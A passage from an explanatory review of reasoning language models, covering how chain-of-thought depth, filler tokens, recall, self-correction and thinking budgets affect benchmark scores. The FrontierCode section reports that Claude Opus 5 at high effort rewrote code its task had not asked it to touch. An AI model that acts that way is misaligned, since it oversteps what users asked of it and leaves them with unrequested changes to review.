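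The original models took these tests without the code tool, so the gains reflect both the training and access to the tool. Access alone would probably not have been enough. On a hard mathematics test, giving the tool to the untrained 30-billion-weight model lowered its score from 66% to 58%, and the model hardly ever used the tool. A version of the smaller model trained only on solutions that used the tool got worse without it, falling from 54.3% to 34.1% on the same test. It kept writing programs in its reasoning and made up their output. The two-stage model predicts this kind of forgetting, because training had strengthened a strategy that no longer worked. Adding solutions written without the tool to the training data recovered most of the loss.

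Training on programming has also improved performance in mathematics. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to predict a program's output by tracking the value of each variable through the code. The reward for each block of code depended on every earlier block being right. The procedure included no mathematics training, but accuracy on mathematics tests rose by an average of 5.33 points. Following a calculation step by step without losing track of a value is useful in both subjects, so the strategies plausibly overlap here.

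### What small models show about frontier systems

The largest model in these experiments has 72 billion weights, and most have fewer than 15 billion. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same amount of training, but that the advantage levels off above about 32 billion weights. They could not test whether this pattern continues beyond 72 billion weights or applies to models that use only part of their weights for each token, as DeepSeek-R1 does.

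Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps and DeepSeek for 10,400, but DeepSeek's steps were smaller, so the total numbers of attempts were closer, at about 1.6 million and 5.3 million. Companies have since used far more reinforcement learning, and small runs do not predict its effects well outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the scores up to step 200, then trained to step 350 to check them. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

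The bigger difference is that the transfer studies mostly train models on one subject, while a company can train on any subject for which it can build a checker and can let the model use tools throughout. A frontier model that does well in both mathematics and programming may have trained directly on both, so its breadth is not evidence of transfer. Strong transfer is not a safe assumption given the small studies, particularly since training on the same mathematics problems helped one model and hurt another on the same planning test.

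The coverage results are hard to extend to frontier models for a similar reason. Measuring a change in coverage requires the model from before reinforcement learning, and the companies with the strongest models don't release it. The small experiments show that accuracy can rise a lot with little or no growth in coverage, so a frontier model's lead on a single attempt doesn't show that training gave it new abilities. They also show that coverage sometimes grows, mostly where the starting model was weak, and even a frontier company's starting model is likely to be weak on the hardest tests.

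## What the extra tokens do inside the model

A long chain of thought could let a model take more steps that depend on one another, do more computation overall, recall related facts, or notice and repair a mistake. Experiments support all four mechanisms, but to different degrees and on different kinds of question.

### Steps that depend on one another

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Within one pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a late layer's result can reach the early layers only through a written token. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out in one pass, the model therefore has to write intermediate results into the text.

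A chain of lookups, which *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) calls pointer chasing, makes the limit easy to see. Eight numbered boxes each contain a number:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The task is to open box 1, then the box whose number is inside it, and so on, seven times. If each layer does one lookup, a model with three layers finds 5, 3 and 2 in one pass and has no layer left for the fourth lookup. If it writes down each result, it produces 5, 3, 2, 8, 4, 7, 6, and each pass needs only one lookup, in the box whose number it wrote last.

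Trained models seem to work through such questions layer by layer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports experiments that altered a model's internal record of each intermediate result. Altering the first result mattered most in the first layer, and altering the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers.

A cleverer method needs fewer layers. The model can work on all eight boxes at once, so in one round it can find where two steps from each box lead. In the next round it can join two of those two-step jumps into a four-step jump. Box 1's two-step jump lands on 3 and box 3's lands on 8, so four steps from box 1 lead to 8. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a design in which k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or 129 steps with ten layers. The design lets every token read later tokens, which ordinary language models don't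 allow.

Theorists state the limit by comparing a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. Almost all known results place a transformer that answers at once inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits for these problems can use many gates side by side, but their depth stays constant however long the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what written steps add for an input of n tokens, assuming some widely believed conjectures:

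| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Possibly slightly more, with no known example of a problem that benefits |
| About n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

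In the proof for the last two rows, the transformer uses its written tokens as the memory of a simple computer and simulates one step of that computer per token. The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would find it.

Composing permutations is the standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. A question might list many shuffles of five cards, each applied to the result of the last, and ask for the final order. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this and two similar tasks. The models needed only a small number of layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but otherwise needed a great many or failed altogether. Checking whether a list contains an odd number of ones, which a model can do in any order, took only one layer and no written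 steps.

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't settle how many steps a real model can manage. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs reduces 1,000 of them to 500, then 250, and reaches a single shuffle in ten rounds, which a model with dozens of layers might have room for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a ceiling for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest can do at most 4,490 elementary operations in sequence in one pass, and the largest, with 27 billion weights, at most 11,662. These are single additions and multiplications, and one step of reasoning probably takes many of them, so the number of reasoning steps per pass is probably much lower. The ceiling applies to each token separately, so a chain of 1,000 tokens raises the total up to a thousandfold.

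*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in models with downloadable weights and has grown slowly in recent years. The measure depends on a model's design, so prompting and reinforcement learning cannot change it. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the time horizon grows more slowly without written steps.

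### How many steps fit in one pass

Actual models fall well short of these ceilings. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave models a map with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre and asked them to name the first point on the branch that ended at a given target. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path, and longer branches require more steps.

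A tiny transformer learned to solve three-step maps in a single pass. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off reached seven after seeing a few examples. The test was lenient because a model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path solved twenty-step maps after only 20 training updates.

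The number of layers does not fully explain this difference. Language models trained only on maps of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step maps could then solve maps of up to eight steps. Earlier work had also taught small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass by mixing easy and hard maps. The models in Xu and colleagues' experiment could carry out longer searches than they could learn from right and wrong answers alone. Written steps therefore seem to add depth and also make the method easier to learn, a benefit that comes from training as much as from thinking time.

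The depth argument explains why a model does better when it writes steps than when it answers at once, but not why reasoning models beat chat models, which can write steps too. Part of the reason is that chat models' written steps stop helping sooner as problems get longer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six strong models on logic puzzles that required between 4 and 32 steps, with 30 puzzles at each length. GPT-4o fell to nearly random accuracy at 8 steps and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 20. Reasoning models stayed accurate on longer puzzles, but all declined. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle, a model with only 4 billion weights scored 40% at 28 steps, and only one of the six, the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, matched it.

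### Room to compute

Extra tokens might help even if they are meaningless. The model runs its full stack of layers at every position, and later positions can use the results. Filler text, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, therefore gives the model room for more computation before it answers.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites two studies from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when answering at once. Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers can nevertheless benefit from filler. They trained a small model to decide whether any three entries in a list of digit strings add up to zero, ignoring carries. The model failed without filler dots and scored 100% with them. At each dot, the model can add one pair of entries, and its next layer can check whether a third entry cancels the sum. The model learned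 this only from examples whose written steps were independent of one another, and not from ordinary worked solutions, where later steps use earlier ones.

Filler tokens such as dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps because they send no result back to the first layer. A model with filler therefore stays inside TC⁰ and still can't be expected to compose a long list of permutations.

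Newer models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, which they had to answer immediately, with no written working. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well, as did repeating the problem five times. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%.

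A reader objected that the prompt might have caused the change. It told the model that the filler would provide extra space to process the problem, and this could have signalled that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt then varied the wording:

| Prompt given to Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2 |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1 |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4 |
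| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1 |
| Filler promised but not supplied | 45.8 |

The gain appeared with the filler and disappeared without it, so the objection fails for this model. Greenblatt ran these checks only on Opus 4.5. He also could not tell whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic, since many of the problems involve a lot of arithmetic.

The effect also varies with the model, the task and the type of filler. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler on the competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on them but fell from 53% to 32% on the arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B. In one set-up, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it almost to zero.

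Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler dots. One task asks for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues translated the model's internal state at each dot into the token it most resembled. One atomic number appeared at the early dots and the other at later ones. When the model was right, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

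To test whether the model relied on this content, they took 500 pairs of simpler questions, which add a given number to a single fact, and copied the internal state at the dots from the first question in each pair into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. Dots placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses them to process what it has already read.

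Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written steps on small systems of equations, where filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. With dots, the intermediate values formed in the same order as when the model answers at once, from lower to higher layers, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give the model more positions to compute with in a single pass, while written steps turn the problem into a series of passes.

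That extra room can explain only a small part of what thinking adds on mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's problems with up to 12,000 thinking tokens, 45 points more than without any working. Filler tokens raised its score without working by about six points.

### Recalling facts

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, found a substantial gain from thinking on questions about a single fact. The depth argument predicts no gain on these questions because they have no steps to write out. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and without search. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a test of short factual questions built from templates.

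Thinking raised accuracy on a single attempt, and the gap remained and often widened as the number of attempts grew to 100. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the untrained model caught up when it had enough attempts. Here the model without thinking did not catch up, so it almost never produced some of the answers it had stored. About 90% of the SimpleQA questions involve only one fact, and thinking did not help more on the complex ones.

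Part of the gain came from having more tokens, even uninformative ones. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original chain. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with thinking off to 0.262 on SimpleQA, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. To check whether turning on thinking mode explained the gain, they also tried the sentence just once. That did less well than the long version, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA, results improved up to about 2,000 dummy tokens, then declined steadily at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. The dummy text did not match real thinking at any length.

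The content of the thinking accounted for most of the gain. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with the question while thinking was turned off. The model did considerably better than with dummy text of similar length. For example, with thinking off, it got the tenth king of Nepal wrong, but it answered correctly when the prompt listed the first nine, which it had recalled while thinking.

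Invented facts in a chain made a wrong answer more likely. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains in which every fact was correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues compared chains that answered the same question. The difference remained but looked much smaller, so difficulty probably explains a good part of the raw gap. They estimate that a system that could check the facts and use only chains without errors would raise accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%.

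Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models fail such questions because they never stored the fact or because they can't retrieve it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, if the article states that Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question asks which band played its first show there.

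GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, with thinking off, did not know roughly a quarter to a third of them. A fact counted as unknown if the model failed even one of four questions about it. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not retrieve directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

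Snell and colleagues expected thinking time to help most when a model already has the knowledge a question requires. The recall studies suggest that it also helps a model recall that knowledge. Some of reasoning models' lead on tests such as GPQA, which require both specialist facts and reasoning, may therefore come from better recall.

### Checking and backtracking

A reasoning model's chain of thought looks most different from a chat model's answer where the model doubts itself, tries another approach or corrects a step. These habits grew during DeepSeek-R1's training. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether they go with right answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion weights, on six tests of text or image questions. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each response contained. For each behaviour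 b, the researchers calculated what they call its lift:

lift(b) = share correct when b is present − share correct when b is absent

The table gives the lift on the text tests, in percentage points. The other columns give how often each behaviour appeared, as a range across tests.

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Chat models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
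| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |

The behaviours that reasoning models show far more often than chat models had little or no positive link with correct answers. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the strongest links, with a lift of 79.6 points, but chat models showed it about as often. The lift is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it marked the responses. This may have made it more likely to label a model overconfident when its answer was wrong.

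Lift measures association and can hide a real benefit. Models correct themselves mostly after making mistakes, so responses with corrections include many that were already going wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, among responses with at least one detected error, accuracy was 39 points higher when the model corrected itself. On a set of school competition problems, reasoning models reached the right answer after an error 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for chat models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the figures were 16.8% and 6.3%. When the judge found no error, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. Much of reasoning models' lead on text questions thus comes from recovering from mistakes, even though they sometimes make more mistakes than chat models.

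Checking doesn't help on every task. On LogiQA2, a test of recognising the structure of arguments, chat models scored 58.4% and reasoning models 54.1%. The chat models took more shortcuts, which worked on this test.

Much of the checking that models do is also superficial. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified 277,534 reasoning steps on mathematics problems, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, and examined what happened after the model's first answer. R1's later checks corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were changes of format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

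Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models failed to correct itself. They stopped each chain after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to work out why its attempt had failed and how to change its approach. This fixed 43 of them, so the models could often find the solution but did not look for it in the right way on their own. The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would spoil, because all 62 answers were known to be wrong. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, checked itself more effectively, so this weakness may be partly specific to the reasoning models of early 2025.

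## How scores and rankings change with the thinking budget

The thinking budget limits how much recalling, computing and checking a reasoning model can do before it answers. Scores usually rise quickly over the first few thousand thinking tokens and more slowly after that. Models differ in how fast their scores rise and where they level off, so the ranking of two models can reverse when the budget changes.

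### One chain with more tokens

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion weights, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It used 32 thinking budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. The gain from another 500 tokens shrank as the budget grew and became negative beyond about 12,000. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so a small fall after the peak is weak evidence that extra thinking did harm, but scores had clearly stopped improving. Earlier studies typically stopped at 8,000 tokens, too low to reach the peak.

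The amount of compute at which accuracy levels off depends on the test. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) estimated the arithmetic operations that 19 open models used per question in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. On school-level mathematics, accuracy levelled off below about 10¹⁶ operations. On the AIME and GPQA Diamond, it kept rising well past that point before it flattened. Models with 1 to 8 billion weights often matched models with more than 30 billion by writing much longer chains of thought, and still used less compute in total. Most points on these curves are different models, not one model at several budgets, so the curves mix the effect of thinking longer with other differences between models.

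Almost every model in that study also used more compute on its wrong answers than on its right ones, so part of any larger budget goes to questions the model will fail anyway.

Stronger models show the same flattening at higher scores. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), reported that the o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase. By July 2026, top scores on the test left little room for further gains. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, while its ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 88.3% at high effort to 90.4% at max.

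Returns don't always shrink steadily as effort rises. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that agents carry out at a command line. The model scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44.4% at xhigh, the setting between high and max. Low effort used 64% fewer output tokens than xhigh, and high effort used 19% fewer. The score therefore rose by about 12 points per doubling of tokens from low to high, and by about 18 from high to xhigh. Max effort scored 43%, but the difference from xhigh is within the noise.

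### Many attempts or one longer one

Extra compute can also go into separate attempts. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64%. The first attempt adds 5 points to that chance and the twentieth adds 1.9. It takes 59 attempts to reach 95%.

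Repeated attempts solve fewer problems when a 5% success rate is an average over problems of uneven difficulty than when it applies to every problem. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Twenty attempts at each problem would solve about 44% of the test, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

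Someone or something also has to recognise the right attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. Only about half of the accepted answers are right:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

With up to 20 attempts, the system submits a right answer about 45% of the time, compared with 64% if its checker were perfect. Proof checkers and thorough software tests make few checking errors.

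Voting needs no checker, but it usually misses an answer that appears in only 5% of attempts, because it amplifies a model's existing tendency. On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority answer from five attempts turns a 60% success rate into 68%, and a 40% rate into 32%. This may partly explain why voting raised o1's AIME score by nine points and GPT-4o's by only four.

One longer chain has an advantage over separate attempts only if the model can notice its mistakes, because it can then repair them without starting again. Take a task of ten steps, each of which the model gets right 80% of the time. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that at least one of two separate attempts succeeds is 20%. If the model can notice a failed step and redo it once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 66% of the time, for an average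 of 12 steps of work. Separate attempts would need about 100 steps to reach the same rate, plus a way to pick the successful one.

Agents working on realistic tasks have trouble with both methods. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 496 long tasks in search, programming, reasoning and tool use, and gave every agent the same large pool of tools. More attempts at a task raised pass@k, but the agents often failed to pick out their correct attempt, so the accuracy of their submitted answers rose much less. The researchers call this the verification gap.

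Li and colleagues tested longer runs by having the software prompt the agent to continue whenever it tried to finish before reaching the set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and on some tasks it fell from the start. Agents sometimes failed tasks in a longer run that they had solved in a shorter one. Some of these reversals are chance, since each budget was a fresh run, but Li and colleagues also think the run's growing history interfered with the agent's original reasoning.

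Several agents can also divide one task among themselves. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a team of ten copies of Claude Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single-agent result, according to Anthropic. The team cost more but finished almost six times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens.

### GIM's sweep over thinking levels

The widest published comparison of thinking levels on one test uses GIM, Meta's benchmark of 820 problems. Experts spent about 11 hours on each problem, including review. One problem is to name the building that hosted a meeting described in a letter dated October 1955. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place. Another problem adds weight limits to the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which makes the textbook solution fail. For 528 of the problems,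 the experts wrote a checklist, usually of about six points, so a model can earn partial credit. The other 292 have a single exact answer. All the problems were private when Patel and colleagues ran the tests, so no model could have trained on them; 615 are now public and 205 remain private.

The scoring model, which treats each thinking level as a separate test-taker, first converts a score p between 0 and 1 into logits:

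y = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then explains the result by the test-taker, the problem and the grader:

y = a × (θ − b) + γ + error

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and γ is the leniency of the language model that graded the answer. Patel and colleagues used five such graders, whose average scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, and estimated all four quantities together. On a problem with a = 1, one extra logit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%.

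They swept 11 models across thinking levels, which made 35 test-takers. These are the largest gains from low to high:

| Model | Gain in ability (logits) | What a score of 50% becomes, if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.88 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.74 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 65% |

For GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, the last increase in thinking budget, from high to extra-high, added only 0.012 logits, well within the margin of error. The test was still hard enough to show a larger gain, since no model got full marks on more than about 39% of the problems.

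Turning thinking on made a bigger difference than any of these steps. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, had an ability of −0.85 with thinking off and +0.17 at medium, a gap of about one logit between two settings of the same base model. Most of the lowest entries on the leaderboard are models running without thinking.

The gains also varied by type of problem. Averaged over models, raising the budget from low to medium added most on spatial and intuitive problems (0.42), followed by procedural and quantitative problems (0.37 each), logical problems (0.31) and constraint satisfaction (0.17). Raising it from medium to high added 0.26 on logic, 0.22 on quantitative problems and 0.21 on constraints, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on spatial problems and general knowledge. The second increase therefore helped most on problems that require working through a calculation or an argument.

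Patel and colleagues conclude that the thinking level matters about as much as the choice of model. This holds for close competitors, because the gain of 0.6 to 0.9 logits from more thinking is as large as the usual gap between neighbouring families. A company that runs the better of two similar models at low effort may therefore get worse results than it would from the other model at high effort. However, the whole leaderboard spans about three logits, so no thinking level moves a model from the bottom to the top.

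The same thinking-budget level can allow different numbers of tokens in different models, so a gain of 0.9 for one model and 0.6 for another doesn't mean that the first uses its tokens better.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

AISI tested frontier models with token budgets many times larger than usual. On its own set of cybersecurity tasks, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached ten million tokens or more, and some tasks needed 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Larger budgets improved results by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, including Humanity's Last Exam.

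Longer tasks need larger budgets. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the institute took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ≈ c × (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens it needs by between 1.6 and 2. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only orders of magnitude, because with k at 1 or less, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

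A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens the measured time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for frontier models was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. That is about a sevenfold increase, whereas the power law suggests that 20 times as many tokens would reach tasks at least 20 times as long if budget were the only obstacle. Most of the longer tasks that a larger budget brings within reach are evidently still too hard to complete reliably.

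The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Applying the same ratio to that estimate would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a small budget understates their lead over older ones. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

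On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. This fits the institute's view that extra computation does little where an agent can't check its own work.

Two kinds of security work show a similar split. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), agents did better with more money and tokens on Cybench, a test of breaking into systems. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks as defenders, spending more did not reliably help, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at a lower cost than other models. The paper recommends testing the effect of a budget by working out what completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at a lower limit. This avoids chance differences between runs, but an agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

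These results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose agents often got worse with longer runs, but the two studies define the budget differently. AISI sets a maximum, so an agent can stop when it has finished, and a task solved within one million tokens still counts as solved at ten million. Li and colleagues set a minimum, so an agent that has the right answer must keep going and may abandon it. Raising the maximum rarely hurts an agent that can check its work, but forcing it to use the whole budget may. Li and colleagues' models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also older than some of AISI's.

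### When more thinking lowers the score

A model that decides how long to think can still think too long. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the model must count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities.

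With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When irrelevant pieces of program code replaced the statistics, its accuracy dropped to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the statistics, and with the code it improved as it reasoned for longer, though from a lower starting point. In the reasoning traces, models consider the simple answer and then go back to the irrelevant details, apparently because they try to use everything in the prompt.

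The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked models to think longer, and they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the largest fall, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions, but it is weaker evidence because confusion may cause a model to write more. On logic puzzles, for example, o3-mini did better when asked to think longer, yet its longer sampled answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

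Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information in the questions. Their experiments show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often it does in ordinary use, because they looked for tasks where it would. The models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, but Anthropic still warns developers in its *Migration guide* that Claude Opus 5 at max effort can overthink simpler tasks.

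Models also divide a limited token budget badly among several questions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven open models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with a single token budget for each exam. The prompt showed how many points each question was worth. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used most of their tokens on the early ones. The point values had almost no effect on the order or on how many tokens the models used for each question.

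As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions that the five smaller models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had also failed when given up to 40,960 tokens for each one alone. Putting the hard, low-value questions first lowered the two strongest models' scores by 16 to 19 points compared with a favourable order. When instructed to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth the most.

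On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower when they divided the budget themselves than when every question got an equal share, by 5.0 points on average. With five questions, they scored 2.6 points higher dividing it themselves. The equal-share version also presented each question separately, so some of its advantage on the longer exams may come from the models not having to deal with 20 problems at once. Dividing a budget poorly could also waste tokens within a long task, where an agent has to decide which part to work on and when to give up on it.

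Sometimes the extra work done in a longer run doesn't raise the score. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scope check that covers how many lines and files the agent changed and whether it stayed within the task. A solution scores zero if it breaks a requirement that the maintainer considers essential.

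Claude Opus 5 scored best on this benchmark at medium effort, with 53.4% on the main set and 63.6% on the extended one. Its scores declined above high effort. According to Anthropic, the model tended to reorganise or improve code that the task hadn't asked it to touch, and the grader penalised this. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered the loss on most of the affected tasks, so the company concludes that the decline is not mainly a limit on the model's ability. That is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in this reading, and the benchmark partly measures whether a model knows what to leave alone. A developer who doesn't add the instruction gets the lower scores, which, to its credit, are the ones Anthropic reported.

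A few reversals come from the testing itself. On one research benchmark, Claude models at high effort occasionally left out the markers around their final report, so the software scored a complete report as empty. In GIM, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at extra-high effort failed, which pulled its raw average below its average at high. When Patel and colleagues treated failed attempts as missing data, extra-high came out ahead. Their approach is reasonable if the connection dropped, as they say it did, but it would be too generous if the model had run out of time while thinking, because the user would have had no answer.

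### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

The harness, the software that runs the model through a test, can change a score by more than any thinking setting does, as results on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 showed in the summer of 2026. Each game takes many moves, and the harness controls how much of its own earlier thinking the model sees before each move.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning from one move to the next and summarized the history when it grew too long. On the public games, the score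 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many output tokens.

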